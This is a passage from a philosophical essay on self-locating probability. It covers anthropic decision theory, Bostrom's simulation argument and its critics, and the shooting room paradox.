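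Comparing more rules gets part of the way there. Suppose ten of the hundred people at Vilenkin's conference can feel a feather on their hat, and they all know that eight of the ten feathered hats are black. If everybody bets on white, 80 people win. If those with feathers bet on black instead, 86 win. Similarly, if instances can use their clocks, the answers that are right most often across history are those that are right most often for each clock reading. So the argument supports using the date, even with the whole of history as the group, provided that the comparison includes the clock-reading rule.

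The physicists James Hartle and Mark Srednicki object that nobody picked us at random, so we aren't justified in reasoning as if somebody had. Azhar and colleagues respond by imagining five clones in identical rooms. Each has a creation number from 1 to 5, given by the order in which they were made, and a second number from 1 to 5, assigned at random. A clone who bets on either number wins $10 if right and loses $1 if wrong. After a hundred rounds of cloning and betting, 99.77% of the final clones have made money, whichever kind of number they bet on. If the two lists of results were labelled X and Y, the clones couldn't tell which list came from the random numbers. This makes it hard to see why one number should have a probability and the other shouldn't. The earlier reply, that such figures are only facts about the group, applies here too.

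### When the number of observers is uncertain

The argument from the expected fraction has a problem if the observers don't know which universe is real. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a fair coin decides whether people run only 500 native copies or also run 4,500 emulated ones. The paper's proposal weights each possible universe by the number of observers in the same subjective state, so each copy should be 82% confident that it is emulated. If every copy says "native", all of them are correct when there is no emulation and a tenth are correct when there is, so the expected fraction of correct copies is 55%. If every copy says "emulated", the expected fraction is 45%. The proposal makes "emulated" the more probable answer, even though "native" gives a higher expected fraction of correct copies.

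Counting right answers instead of taking fractions reverses the result. "Emulated" is right for an expected 2,250 copies and "native" for 500. So the claim that the principle maximizes the expected fraction of correct observers needs the paper's restriction on its proof, that the observers know which universe they are in.

Azhar and colleagues have a separate argument for the other cases. Suppose every copy has a number, from 1 to 500 in the small universe and from 1 to 5,000 in the large one, and you learn that yours is 7. Each universe contains exactly one copy with that number, so they assume that the two universes are equally likely once you know your number. They also assume that in the large universe you were equally likely to have any of the 5,000 numbers. These assumptions imply that the large universe was ten times as likely as the small one before you learned your number.

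Anyone who accepts SSA with all the copies in one class would reject the first assumption. A copy has a 1/500 chance of being number 7 in the small universe and a 1/5,000 chance in the large one, so learning the number shifts the odds from even to ten to one in favour of the small universe. The conclusion follows from the two assumptions, but the argument won't persuade someone who wasn't already inclined to count copies as SIA does.

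The paper also uses this weighting only within a single theory. Weighting rival theories by their number of observers would lead to the presumptuous philosopher's conclusion, which the paper calls absurd. A copy should therefore be 82% confident that it is emulated if one theory predicts both outcomes with equal probability, but 45% confident if two equally likely theories predict one outcome each. A program that thinks the odds are even may not know which case applies.

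### Choosing a policy for every instance

Perhaps an instance doesn't need a credence, and should choose what is best for all the copies that decide as it does, as dadadarren suggested for people who care about a group. On this view, an instance that works out where it is and then acts is only approximating the best policy, and counting simulations is pointless.

*Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2011) develops such a theory from the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her only on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of it, and wake her again on Tuesday. Whenever she wakes, her credence in heads should be 1/2 under SSA, with only these awakenings in the reference class, and 1/3 under SIA. Over many repetitions, a Beauty who always guesses tails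 is right in two thirds of her awakenings but in only half of the experiments. Armstrong concludes that probability is the wrong tool for the problem. His theory derives Beauty's decision from the ordinary probability of the coin and what she wants, without assigning a probability to her being in any particular awakening.

If we know how many copies of each kind there are, a policy for Windows 95 gives the same results as a credence, as the earlier ticket bet showed. In the original clock example, nine of every eleven copies with late clocks are emulated and two are native, so all eleven should buy a ticket that pays a dollar to emulated copies at any price below 82 cents. Choosing a policy still requires knowing how many copies of each kind will follow it.

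This remains true when some copies' decisions matter more than others'. Suppose a wrong guess costs $100 on a real PC and $1 in an emulator. If all eleven copies say "emulated", the two native ones lose $200 in total. If they all say "native", the nine emulated ones lose $9. The best policy is therefore to say "native", although most copies are emulated. A single copy acting on its credence would also say "native", since an 18% chance of losing $100 is worse than an 82% chance of losing $1.

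The two approaches can recommend different actions when copies care mainly about themselves. Suppose ninety out of a hundred copies have clocks that show the 1990s and ten have clocks that show a late date. If all ninety pay $1 into a fund, each of the ten will receive $20. Before looking at their clocks, all hundred would sign a binding agreement to pay, because each would gain $1.10 on average. But a selfish copy that has seen the 1990s on its clock knows that it would only lose a dollar by paying, so it would refuse unless something held it to the agreement.

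Armstrong has a similar doubt about Beauty, who on Monday might be unwilling to give up a chocolate so that her Tuesday self could have three. Identical copies can want different things, just as two nationalists who both believe in "my country right or wrong" can be on opposite sides. Armstrong therefore distinguishes a Beauty who cares only about some outside cause from one who cares about everybody's total welfare, one who cares about the average, and one who cares only about herself. The theory allows a person to commit her later selves to a policy, as long as they remember it and still share her preferences. On Sunday Beauty can commit both of her later selves, but on Monday she can't commit her Tuesday self, who will have forgotten. A program could make such a commitment before being copied, and every copy would remember it.

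The fund also shows a limit of Good's proof. The evidence on the clocks is free, yet selfish copies that look before deciding end up with nothing, while copies that commit before looking gain $1.10 on average. The proof assumes that a person's choice doesn't affect the circumstances that determine its payoff. Here the payoff to a copy with a late clock depends on what the other copies choose, and they all reason alike. So a copy can do best by following a policy it chose without looking at the clock, though it should still look if it wants to know the date.

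When the number of copies is uncertain, the best policy can also depend on more than credences. The earlier bet was worth 82 cents to copies that cared about the total and 45 cents to those that cared about the average. One could try to make credences and policy agree by changing the credences. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) examines whether people who follow causal decision theory, and so consider only what their own act would cause, can choose the policy that is best in advance if they hold suitable self-locating beliefs. In the formal version, those beliefs can depend on the decision problem and the policy, but not on how much anyone values the outcomes. Without that condition, one could call almost any choice rational by adjusting the credences to fit it. A copy may have good reason to keep a promise to pay into the fund, but that isn't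 a reason to change its mind about the date.

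## The simulation argument as a count across history

Bostrom's 2003 simulation argument puts people in much the same position as the conscious Windows 95. If later civilizations run enough simulations of their own past, most people with experiences like ours will be simulated, and we should take seriously the possibility that we are too. The argument depends on a count across all of history, and its critics disagree about who belongs in the count and what we already know about ourselves.

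### From computing power to a fraction

Bostrom starts by assuming that a computer running the right program would have experiences, as a brain does. He also assumes that a technologically mature civilization, which he calls posthuman, would have far more computing power than it needed to simulate its ancestors. Thomas quotes Bostrom's estimate that a single computer with the mass of a planet could simulate the whole mental history of humankind in one second, using less than a millionth of its processing power. The simulators would only have to reproduce what the simulated people looked at or measured, not every atom.

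Let *f*ₚ be the fraction of human-level civilizations that become posthuman, *f*ᵢ the fraction of those that want to simulate their ancestors, and *N* the average number of simulations that an interested civilization runs. If every history, original or simulated, contains about the same number of people, the simulated fraction of everyone with human-type experiences is

*f*ₛᵢₘ = *f*ₚ *f*ᵢ *N* / (*f*ₚ *f*ᵢ *N* + 1)

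Suppose one civilization in ten survives to the posthuman stage, one in a hundred of those is interested in running simulations, and each interested one runs a million. There are then a thousand simulated histories for every original one, and *f*ₛᵢₘ is 99.9%. Because *N* could be enormous, *f*ₛᵢₘ is close to 1 unless *f*ₚ or *f*ᵢ is close to 0.

Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, concludes that at least one of three propositions is true: humanity is very likely to go extinct before the posthuman stage, posthuman civilizations are extremely unlikely to run many simulations of their past, or we are almost certainly living in a simulation.

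The formula only describes a population, so the step to "we" needs a further principle. Bostrom calls it the bland indifference principle. If SIM is the claim that I am simulated,

Cr(SIM | *f*ₛᵢₘ = *x*) = *x*

where Cr stands for credence. He supports it with an analogy about DNA. Suppose 60% of people carry a certain sequence that has no effect anyone can notice. If you know this and nothing else that bears on whether you carry it, you should be 60% confident that you do.

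According to Birch (2012), in *On the 'Simulation Argument' and Selective Scepticism*, the argument implies that your credence in being simulated should be at least about as high as your credence that the first two propositions are both false. Someone who is 70% confident that civilizations die out early or don't run simulations should therefore be about 30% confident of being simulated. Bostrom says only that he gives the hypothesis a "substantial probability". Thomas reads him as having a credence of about a third that most people are simulated.

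### Who is in the fraction

The count includes people who don't exist yet. In the FAQ, Bostrom compares the numbers of simulated and non-simulated people with experiences like ours who will ever have lived. If our descendants run their first ancestor simulation in the year 3000, the count already includes the people in it.

The simulation argument counts people across history. Thomas notes that the shares should be weighted by time. A million people simulated for an hour each would then contribute only 114 years of experience, less than two long lives.

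The formula also contains a mistake, which Bostrom and Kulczycki (2011) try to correct in *A patch for the simulation argument*. Most people could be unsimulated even if most civilizations became posthuman and ran ancestor simulations. Suppose that 99 civilizations out of 100 become posthuman after 10¹¹ people have lived in each, and that each then simulates its past a thousand times. Together they simulate 9.9 × 10¹⁵ people. The hundredth civilization never becomes posthuman, but 10¹⁸ people live in it before it dies out. Fewer than 1% of all people are then simulated.

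One of their patches is to assume that the length of the period before the posthuman stage doesn't vary by a vast factor between civilizations. The other uses evidence about one's position in history. In the example, people who know that they are among the first 10¹¹ members of their civilization can ignore nearly everyone in the hundredth civilization. That leaves 10¹³ original people and 9.9 × 10¹⁵ simulated ones, so they should be 99.9% confident of being simulated. This second patch changes the reference class from people in general to people at our apparent point in history.

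If the universe contains infinitely many simulated people and infinitely many unsimulated ones, the fraction who are simulated has no definite value. Bostrom suggests starting at the point in space and time, in the lowest level of reality, where the computer running our simulation would be. He would measure the simulated share of people within a sphere around that point and use the value the share approaches as the sphere grows. The sphere expands into the past and future as well as outwards, so this is still a count across history.

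### The objection that we may be early

One objection to the simulation argument is that all the simulated people may live in the future, and we came before them. This objection relies on a date count, in which everyone alive now is an original because nobody has built an ancestor simulation yet. Bostrom replies in the FAQ that we could be early, but that the question is how probable this is. Nobody, original or simulated, can tell which generation they belong to, and if everyone guesses that they are early, nearly all of them are wrong. With a thousand simulated histories for every original one, only one person in 1,001 would be right.

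The reply works only if people can't tell whether they live before the first simulation or inside one. Anyone certain of living before the first simulation would have no reason to count the later ones, however many there were going to be. But our evidence that it is 2026 consists of calendars, news reports and memories, and a good simulation of 2026 would contain all of them, just as an emulated copy of Windows 95 can have its clock set back. Our not having built simulations yet is no better evidence, since simulated people in 2026 would say the same about their own world.

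Bostrom therefore needs a class that contains everyone to whom it seems to be about 2026, whatever the date is outside the simulation. This class falls between those used in a plain history count and a plain date count. Restricting the count to minds running at the same moment would not help, because a simulated person doesn't know what that moment is. Kipping (2020) defends counting over all times in *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument*, pointing out that someone could pause, slow down or speed up a simulation, so time inside it needn't match time outside.

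### Weatherson's objections

The bland indifference principle can't hold for every property. You may know that few people like spaghetti westerns and still be sure that you do, because you have better evidence about your own tastes than the share of people who have them. In *Are You a Sim?*, Weatherson looks for a version that avoids this problem and still implies that our credence that we are simulated should equal *f*ₛᵢₘ.

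Weatherson shows that restricting the principle to properties that a person doesn't know whether they have leads to a contradiction. In his example, a woman named Rat knows that over 90% of human-like minds are simulated. Last night she stubbed her toe while drinking beer, watching baseball, listening to bootleg recordings in a rocking chair and thinking about Bostrom's argument. Call anyone who has had such an experience a C, and define a "suman" as either a human who is a C or a simulated person who isn't. Almost nobody is a C, so nearly all simulated people are sumans, and over 85% of human-like minds are sumans.

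Rat doesn't know whether she is simulated, so she doesn't know whether she is a suman either. Under the principle, she should be over 90% confident that she is simulated and over 85% confident that she is a suman. She must therefore be over 75% confident that she is a simulated suman. A simulated suman is by definition not a C, so she must be less than 25% confident that she had the evening she remembers.

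"Suman" is an absurd category, but Weatherson argues that no purely formal rule can exclude it and keep "human". Each term can be defined using the other, since a human is either a suman who is a C or a non-suman who is not a C. This resembles Nelson Goodman's puzzle about "grue", an invented colour word that fits the emeralds examined so far as well as "green" does but leads to different predictions about the others.

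Rat can avoid the contradiction by using everything she knows and counting only the Cs. Among Cs, the sumans are exactly the humans, so her two credences add to 100%. But this replaces *f*ₛᵢₘ with the share of Cs who are simulated. The example doesn't give that share, and if Rat is the only C who ever lives, she is human.

Weatherson next suggests that the principle governs the credences people should have before they look at any evidence about themselves. Bostrom accepts this reading, according to Birch. On this reading, Rat's evidence must be equally likely whether or not she is simulated. Weatherson gives several reasons to doubt that it is. Seeing a dagger may be different evidence from having a simulated experience of one, even if the two feel the same. If evidence consists of what happens to one's sense organs, a simulated person without eyes can't have the same evidence as someone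 with working eyes. Two pieces of evidence can also be neutral separately but favour one side when combined. Finally, having no reason to think that Rat's evidence is likelier for a human isn't the same as having a reason to think that it is equally likely either way.

Weatherson concludes that Rat can be very confident that she is human without being irrational, even though she knows that most minds like hers are simulated.

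In *The simulation argument*, Bostrom (2005) replied to the points about evidence and about grue-like categories, and explained how his argument differs from older brain-in-a-vat puzzles. Thomas reports that, on evidence, Bostrom argued that where simulations are common, illusions are everywhere, so a person who knows this can't take what they see at face value. On brains in vats, according to the FAQ, Bostrom starts by trusting our ordinary beliefs about the world and then gives empirical reasons to revise them, but we have no such reasons to think that many brains are in vats, so the mere possibility shouldn't worry us.

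The reply about illusions seems right as far as Rat's decisions go. She may have better evidence than her simulated counterparts, but she can't tell that she does, and they would claim the same. But the reply doesn't show that she should use the share of human-like minds in general, and her evening in the rocking chair suggests that she shouldn't.

### Grace's count of misled minds

In the essay that prompted the comment about Windows 95, Grace asks how a very rich civilization would divide its computing power. She uses "simulation" for any mind that is misled about where it is, so a program that knows it is running on a server in the year 3000 counts as a mind in the real world.

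A misled mind takes about as many resources to run as one that knows where it is, and Grace sees no reason for a civilization to use radically more resources on misled ones. She infers that, averaged over all the places and times where minds believe they are, most minds are right, and she guesses the ratio is at least a thousand to one. Most people who seem to live in our time would be simulated only if our time were simulated over a thousand times as heavily as the average. Simulating it might take very few resources, but so would astronomically many other things a civilization could do, and with finite resources it could do only a few of them.

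Two commenters replied with numerical examples. In the first, each original civilization simulates 100,000 others, of which 100 wrongly believe they are original and the rest know they are simulated. In the second, 10¹² people live before ancestor simulations become easy to run. Over the following millennia, their civilization creates 10¹⁸ virtual minds and misleads one in 10,000 of them, or 10¹⁴, into thinking they live in the earlier period. The last row of the table changes the second example so that the misled minds are spread over apparent times in the same proportions as minds that know where they are.

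| | Originals | Misled minds who seem to be early | All misled minds | Misled share of everyone | Misled share of those who seem to be early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example (civilizations) | 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.1% | 99% |
| Second example (minds) | 10¹² | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁴ | 0.01% | 99% |
| Second example, spread out | 10¹² | 10⁸ | 10¹⁴ | 0.01% | 0.01% |

All three rows are consistent with Grace's guess that minds that are right about their location outnumber those that are wrong by about a thousand to one or more. But in the first two rows, people in our apparent situation are almost certainly wrong about their location.

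Whether they are wrong depends on how often simulators choose our location. Let *r* be the number of misled minds for every mind that isn't misled. Let *a* be the fraction of misled minds who seem to be where we seem to be, and *b* the fraction of the other minds who really are there. The odds that someone in our apparent situation is misled are

*r* × *a* / *b*

If simulators have no special interest in our period, *a* equals *b* and the odds are *r*, as Grace suggests. With her figure of *r* = 1/1,000, *a*/*b* must exceed 1,000 for the misled to be the majority. If the future is as big as the second commenter imagines, *b* is one in a million, so simulators would need to set only a thousandth of their misled minds in the whole period before simulations. Another commenter argued similarly that because there is only one of us, a few simulations are enough to create the uncertainty.

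Grace answered the first commenter that she doubted there would be a hundred times as many people in deceptive simulations as in base reality, because the resources per mind are about the same. She added that if minds who know they are simulated also count as minds in the world, they far outnumber the deceived ones, and the chance of being mistaken is low again. The second part of this reply doesn't help us, because we are not among the minds who know they are simulated. The civilization in the example also isn't extravagant, since it devotes 999 times as many resources to informed simulations as to deceptive ones. The people in its deceptive simulations outnumber only the people in its early history, who were few by its later standards.

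Grace makes a stronger point in asking whether anyone would want so many simulations of us. A further commenter guessed, with very little confidence, that more than one part in 100,000 of everything would be simulations run for science or to work out how to bargain with distant civilizations, and that perhaps half of those would match our rough location. If we treat that as a share of minds and keep the second commenter's figure for original minds, five misled minds would match our situation for every real one, and we would be 83% likely to be simulated. If the guess were ten times too high, the probability would drop to 33%. Harris's *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* defends the view that posthuman civilizations wouldn't run many simulations of their history, and concludes that Bostrom's argument gives little reason to think we are in one.

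Grace's informed future minds are also a problem for Bostrom's formula, which counts only people who live before the posthuman stage as originals. The philosopher David Chalmers notes in the *Online Appendices for Reality+* that the argument also needs simulated people to outnumber unsimulated posthumans with human-type experiences. If all the informed minds in the second example are such posthumans, only 0.01% of minds with human-type experiences are simulated, even though the civilization survived and ran a vast number of simulations. Counting only those who seem to live before simulations, as in the table's last column, preserves Bostrom's conclusion.

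### What the Windows 95 comment adds

The comment about Windows 95 uses Bostrom's way of counting in its simplest form and gets the opposite result. In Bostrom's terms, *f*ₚ is 1, since we developed computers that can run huge numbers of Windows 95 emulations, but people actually ran only a small number of them. The comment is therefore an example in support of the second proposition, not an objection to counting across history.

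Comparing it with Arkanoid also shows why we can learn little about any one location from an average over all of them. Someone who knew only the average for old software couldn't work out what share of either program's instances are emulated.

### Trusting physics but not one's hands

Birch objects that the simulation argument makes conflicting assumptions about our evidence. Its claims about computing power depend on good evidence about the physical limits of computation. Its indifference principle applies only if we have no good evidence about whether we are simulated, and therefore none that we have real human hands. But our access to facts about our own hands seems at least as good as our access to facts about what planet-sized computers can do. If so, we can't have good evidence about the limits of computation while having none about our hands.

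Bostrom could give up the second claim and admit that we have evidence of being physical humans. He could still keep the three propositions, but we could then assign very little credence to being simulated.

He could instead give up the first. In the FAQ, he argues that the conclusion holds either way. If we are in a simulation, the third proposition is true. If we aren't, our physics is reliable and supports the three propositions as before. Birch accepts that this would establish a weaker claim with four options: we are simulated, or civilizations die out, or they lose interest, or most people are simulated. (Being simulated doesn't guarantee that most people are, because the real limits of computing might allow only a few simulations.) But someone can accept the weaker claim without having much credence in being simulated.

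Suppose somebody tells you that 60% of people carry the DNA sequence, but only non-carriers reliably hear the true figure. If you are a carrier, the real share might be anything, so it isn't clear that you should be at least 60% confident of being one. Or suppose you start out 1% confident that you are simulated, and 50% confident that, if you aren't, most people are. You then learn for certain that if you aren't simulated, most people are. Your confidence that you are simulated rises only to about 2%.

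The remaining option is to argue that we do know more about computing than about our hands. On this view, we can observe powerful computers even in a simulation, and the real machine must be at least as powerful as the ones it simulates. Birch replies that the simulators wouldn't have to build those computers. They could simulate one observer's experience of reading about them, which would take very little computing power. Simulated evidence could also make the real machine seem less powerful than it is. The PC that an emulated Windows 95 appears to run on may be too weak to emulate Windows 95 at all, while the real machine could run a great many copies.

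Birch allows one exception, based on Elga's duplicates. Suppose you know that a real person and a simulated one have exactly the same experiences, and that the real one's beliefs about physics are justified. Then your beliefs about physics are justified whichever of them you are, and you are unsure only about where you are. If the two differ only in the colour they see when they look at bananas, only your beliefs about bananas are called into doubt. Bostrom's argument would therefore work if simulated people were generally as well informed as real ones about the limits of computing. Birch sees no reason to expect that, because posthuman civilizations might enjoy giving their creations misleading laws of physics.

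We would have to estimate the number of simulations from inside a world that might be one of them. A conscious Windows 95 with accurate figures for its own history would not have this problem, because those figures describe the world that contains both the native and the emulated copies.

### Simulated people with different bookshelves

Carlsmith accepts for the sake of argument that our picture of the world is right and that humanity will run vast numbers of simulations. He then asks whether any of the simulated people would have our observations.

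He compares two cases. In the first, you wake in a white room with the number 3 on your hand. A sign says that someone named Bob made nine simulated people and one real one, put them in rooms like this, and gave each a number drawn from a hat. If the sign is true, you should be about 90% confident that you are simulated. In the second, the sign says that the nine simulated people are squid-people with tentacles and that the real one is human. You look down and see human arms. If this sign is true, you are the real person, and the nine simulated people don't affect the probability that you are simulated.

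Carlsmith argues that our ordinary picture of the world puts us in the second case. If a future government allowed only simulations of squid-people, or only low-resolution ones, or only ones in which everybody is unusually attractive and happy, we could tell ourselves apart from every simulated person. The same is true if the government tries to reproduce history accurately but has lost the record of which books were on your shelves, because none of its simulated people has exactly your books. If you draw a map of the world starting with the person who sees those books, then add the simulations in that person's future, you know where you are on the map.

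This is the same reasoning as in the example of Rat's stubbed toe, and it also follows from using the narrowest reference class. Carlsmith thinks it fails to prove that you are real, because it assumes that the person with your books is an original. Suppose there are one original person and 99 simulated ones, each with a different one of a million equally likely arrangements of books. The chance that the original has your arrangement is one in a million, and the chance that one of the simulated people has it is 99 in a million. So if you assume nothing about whether the books' owner is original or simulated, you should be 99% confident that you are simulated.

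On Carlsmith's preferred version of the argument, anyone who believes in a world where unsimulated people see these books and run simulations should also give weight to similar worlds where a simulated person sees them. The argument then depends on the prior probability of those other worlds. The symmetry between the worlds is almost perfect in the bookshelf case but doubtful in the squid case. Your human arms wouldn't show that you were real if squid-people were as likely to evolve and simulate nine humans as humans were to evolve and simulate nine squid-people, but few of us would give the two equal odds. Carlsmith is wary of this version too, because it needs some standard for how similar the worlds must be, and because a very unlikely world with enough copies of you might dominate the calculation, much as it does for the presumptuous philosopher.

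### Thomas's expected ratio

Thomas tries to meet the objection about evidence by changing what we need to know. The usual argument needs the ratio of simulated to non-simulated people to be high. If we are simulated, we have little evidence about that ratio, because we have never seen the world outside. Thomas therefore asks what ratio we should expect on the assumption that we aren't simulated, when our physics and history can be taken at face value. If *F* means "I am simulated", *G* means "I am not", and *E* is all one's evidence, he argues that

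Odds(*F* : *G* | *E*) ≥ the expected ratio of simulated to non-simulated people, given *E* and *G*

The ratio is taken within a reference class, for which Thomas suggests people living on minor variants of Earth in the 21st century.

In his example, you think that if you aren't simulated, there is a 90% chance that nobody in the class is and a 10% chance that there are 100 simulated people for each real one. The expected ratio of simulated to real people is then 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10. Being real in a world without simulations is nine times as likely as being real in a world with them. Being simulated is 100 times as likely as being real in a world with simulations, because that world has 100 simulated people for each real one. These three possibilities are in the proportions 9 : 1 : 100, so the odds of being simulated are 100 to 10, or 10 to 1, which matches the expected ratio. Your confidence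 that you are simulated should therefore be at least 10/11, or about 91%, even though you think simulations are unlikely if you aren't simulated.

The example also applies to the person who started out 1% confident of being simulated and gave a credence of almost 50% to being real in a world where most people are simulated. If such a world has 100 simulated people for each real one, Thomas's rule requires being simulated there to be 100 times as likely as being real there, so nobody could consistently hold those credences.

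The result depends heavily on what the 10% means. In the proportions 9 : 1 : 100, the world with simulations has 101 of the 110 parts, so your overall credence in it is 92%. If you instead gave that world a 10% credence before considering your own place in it, and then divided the 10% among its inhabitants, you would be only 9.9% confident of being simulated. Because real people are so rare in that world, the chance that you were in it, given that you were real, would be about 0.1%, and the expected ratio would be 0.11 instead of 10. Thomas's inequality holds in both cases.

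Carlsmith objects that Thomas applies the lesson of the classic argument at one step but not at the next. That lesson is presumably that anyone who isn't simulated probably lives in a world with few simulations. If so, it is hard to see why the expected ratio should be high on the assumption that we aren't simulated. Thomas could answer that this assumption lets us make ordinary forecasts about computers and how our descendants will use them. A forecaster who gives a 10% chance to ancestor simulations is surely imagining a future that follows from our real present, but probably hasn't asked whether being real is already evidence against that future. The 10% can therefore be read as a probability before or after taking into account that we are real, and these two readings differ in the same way as SIA and the narrowest version of SSA.

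Thomas treats the reference class as a tool you can choose for convenience, provided you have little relevant evidence beyond belonging to it. If the class requires exactly your own evidence, it leaves nothing out, but you may not expect it to contain many simulated people. A class of nearly everyone who ever lived may contain plenty of simulated people, but it leaves out much of your evidence.

For example, we ordinarily think we know that the universe is billions of years old and mostly lifeless. Simulators would need fewer resources to make a small inhabited region that appears to be part of a vast lifeless universe. If the class includes only people whose universe really is vast, few of them are simulated. If the class is broader, what we think we know about the universe seems to be extra evidence that we are real. Thomas suggests that our evidence may concern only how the universe appears,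 or that a high expected ratio may prevent us from knowing that it is as it appears. He admits he has no compelling argument for the second suggestion. He adds that if the expected ratio is high enough, moderately good evidence of being real won't outweigh it.

### Kipping's model, and what finding simulations would show

Kipping thinks that plain counting has led people to overstate the odds, as when Elon Musk put the chance that we are in base reality at one in billions. Such figures assume that civilizations do run simulations. Kipping combines Bostrom's first two propositions into one hypothesis, that nobody ever runs them, and gives it the same prior probability as the hypothesis that somebody does. If *M* is the number of simulated realities on the second hypothesis, the probability that we are in the original reality is

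1/2 + 1 / (2(*M* + 1))

This is always above one half, so we are slightly more likely to be real than simulated, however many simulations there are.

The result follows from the choice of equal priors. If *q* is the prior probability that somebody runs simulations, the chance that we are simulated is *q* × *M*/(*M* + 1), which approaches *q* as *M* grows. With *q* = 90%, it could be almost 90%. If each of Bostrom's three propositions got equal credence, instead of two of them being combined, it would be about a third. Bostrom would agree that the answer depends on how much credence the first two propositions get, so the model is a stronger objection to Musk's claim than to Bostrom's argument. The same calculation gave an instance of Windows 95 a 45% credence in being emulated under the narrowest reference class.

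Kipping also considers the evidence that we haven't created any simulations ourselves, which on his model slightly favours the hypothesis that nobody does. But the model classifies realities by whether they ever create simulations, while our evidence covers only the time up to now. An original civilization that will build its first simulation in 300 years counts as one that creates simulations, although it currently looks like one that never does. This mistake hardly changes the result, because there are so many simulated realities that the one original makes little difference.

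Kipping and Thomas disagree about what we should conclude if we start running simulations. Kipping says this would make it very probable that we are simulated. Thomas attributes a similar view to Bostrom but argues that finding simulations needn't raise that probability and could lower it.

His example is a ground-level world that creates 100 simulated worlds, each of which creates 100 more. Of the 10,101 worlds, 10,000 contain no simulations. If we knew reality was arranged this way and then found simulations in our own world, we would have to be in one of the 101 worlds that contain some. The odds of being simulated would fall from 10,100:1 to 100:1.

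Kipping's formula gives the same final odds for this arrangement. But someone who starts with his equal priors begins at almost exactly 1 to 1, because they assign half their credence to a world without simulations. Finding simulations rules out that world, so the odds rise to 100 to 1. The same discovery lowers the odds towards that answer for someone who was already confident that simulations exist somewhere.

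It also matters which worlds contain simulations. Bostrom suggests in the FAQ that simulators might save computing power by stopping the people they simulate from running simulations of their own. If they always did, only the original world would contain genuine simulations, and people who found themselves running some could conclude that they were real. But they would first have to know that the people in their simulations were conscious. Thomas says that someone looking at a secret laboratory full of simulations sees only that the computers are busy, and that it isn't clear why a simulated person would be more likely to see this than a real one.

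## Groups that grow over time

When a group keeps growing, most of its members come late, whereas most copies in the invented Windows 95 table ran early. If the total multiplies by ten with every new batch, the latest batch always contains 90% of all members so far. A count across history then depends heavily on when the growth stops, and the event that stops it may be the one that members of the group are trying to predict.

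### The shooting room

The philosopher John Leslie devised the shooting room, a puzzle about a group that grows over time. *The Shooting-Room Paradox and Conditionalizing on Measurably Challenged Sets* (Bartha and Hitchcock 1999) analyses a version in which an executioner calls one person into a room and rolls two dice. If both show a six, he kills everyone in the room and the game ends. Otherwise he lets them go and rolls again with nine new people, then ninety, then nine hundred, and so on. The supply of people is unlimited, and nobody enters twice.

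A double six is practically certain to come up eventually. If it comes in the third round, a hundred people have entered and ninety of them die. If the game ends in any round after the first, exactly 90% of everyone who entered dies, although each group had only a 1 in 36 chance of dying.

George is in the room, waiting for the roll. His chance of dying seems to be 1/36, since the dice are fair. His mother, Tracy, knows that he entered and later hears that the game is over. She knows that 90% of the players died and has no other news of George, so she seems to have reason to be 90% confident that he is dead. But both of them knew from the start that the game would end, so it is hard to see why the news that it has ended would make such a difference.

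Part of the answer is that a frequency needn't match a chance if the results determine when the counting stops. Here the executioner stops as soon as the largest group so far dies. Bartha and Hitchcock mention drug trials, in which doctors may have an ethical duty to continue a treatment that seems to work and to stop one that doesn't. This explains how both figures can be true of the game, but it doesn't explain what George or Tracy should believe.

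### A limit on the number of rounds

Suppose the executioner stops after a fixed number of rounds even if he hasn't rolled a double six, and lets the last group go. If round *i* has *n*ᵢ people, the game reaches that round with probability (35/36)ⁱ⁻¹. Adding up the rounds gives

expected entrants = Σ *n*ᵢ × (35/36)ⁱ⁻¹

expected deaths = Σ *n*ᵢ × (35/36)ⁱ⁻¹ × 1/36

Every term in the second sum is 1/36 of the matching term in the first, so expected deaths divided by expected entrants is exactly 1/36, whatever the group sizes and however many rounds the executioner allows. With a limit of three rounds, the possible games are as follows.

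| Result | Probability | Entrants | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double six in round 1 | 2.8% | 1 | 1 |
| Double six in round 2 | 2.7% | 10 | 9 |
| Double six in round 3 | 2.6% | 100 | 90 |
| No double six | 91.9% | 100 | 0 |

The game has 94.8 expected entrants and 2.63 expected deaths. The 90% figure leaves out the people in the last row, who enter a game in which nobody dies.

People in games that end without a double six still matter when the limit is so high that such games are rare. With a limit of 200 rounds, only about one game in 280 ends this way, but each of these has the maximum number of entrants. Bartha and Hitchcock's formula implies that these games contain 157/162, or about 97%, of the expected entrants. The other 5/162 are in games that end with a double six, where 90% of entrants die, so 1/36 of all expected entrants die (5/162 × 90%).

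So George and Tracy can both be right if there is a limit. George should give his death a probability of 1/36. Tracy should do the same when she hears that he has entered, and raise it to 90% if she then hears that the game ended with a double six. She learns something from the double six because George's entering was strong evidence of a long game, and most people in long games are in games where nobody dies.

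The result under SSA depends on the reference class. If the class contains only the people who enter, SSA leaves out the evidence that George gets from entering. It averages the death rate over possible games, weighting each by its ordinary probability regardless of how many people are in it. With a limit of 200 rounds, George should then be almost 90% confident that he will die, even though the executioner hasn't yet rolled a pair of fair dice. If the class also contains everyone in a fixed pool of people whom the executioner might have called, SSA gives him a 1/36 chance of dying, as SIA does.

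### No limit on the number of rounds

Without a limit, the expected number of entrants is infinite, because each term in the sum is 35/36 × 10, or about 9.7, times the one before. The expected number of deaths is also infinite, so their ratio is undefined. The games without a double six, which contained 97% of the entrants under any high limit, now have probability zero.

Bartha and Hitchcock suppose that everyone has a number that determines when the executioner will call them. Under the standard rules of probability, George can't consider all the numbers equally likely, because equal probabilities would add up to zero or infinity instead of one. He has to consider sufficiently high numbers less likely than low ones. But whatever probabilities he uses, his chance of dying if he enters is 1/36. For each round, the probability that he enters and dies in it is 1/36 of the probability that he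 enters in it, so the same ratio holds for the totals over all rounds.

On this approach, Tracy's 90% is a mistake because she treats all the places in the game as equally likely to be George's. Suppose his probability of having number *i* is 1/2ⁱ, and the game ended in the third round. He would have died only if his number was from 11 to 100, which has a probability of about 0.1%.

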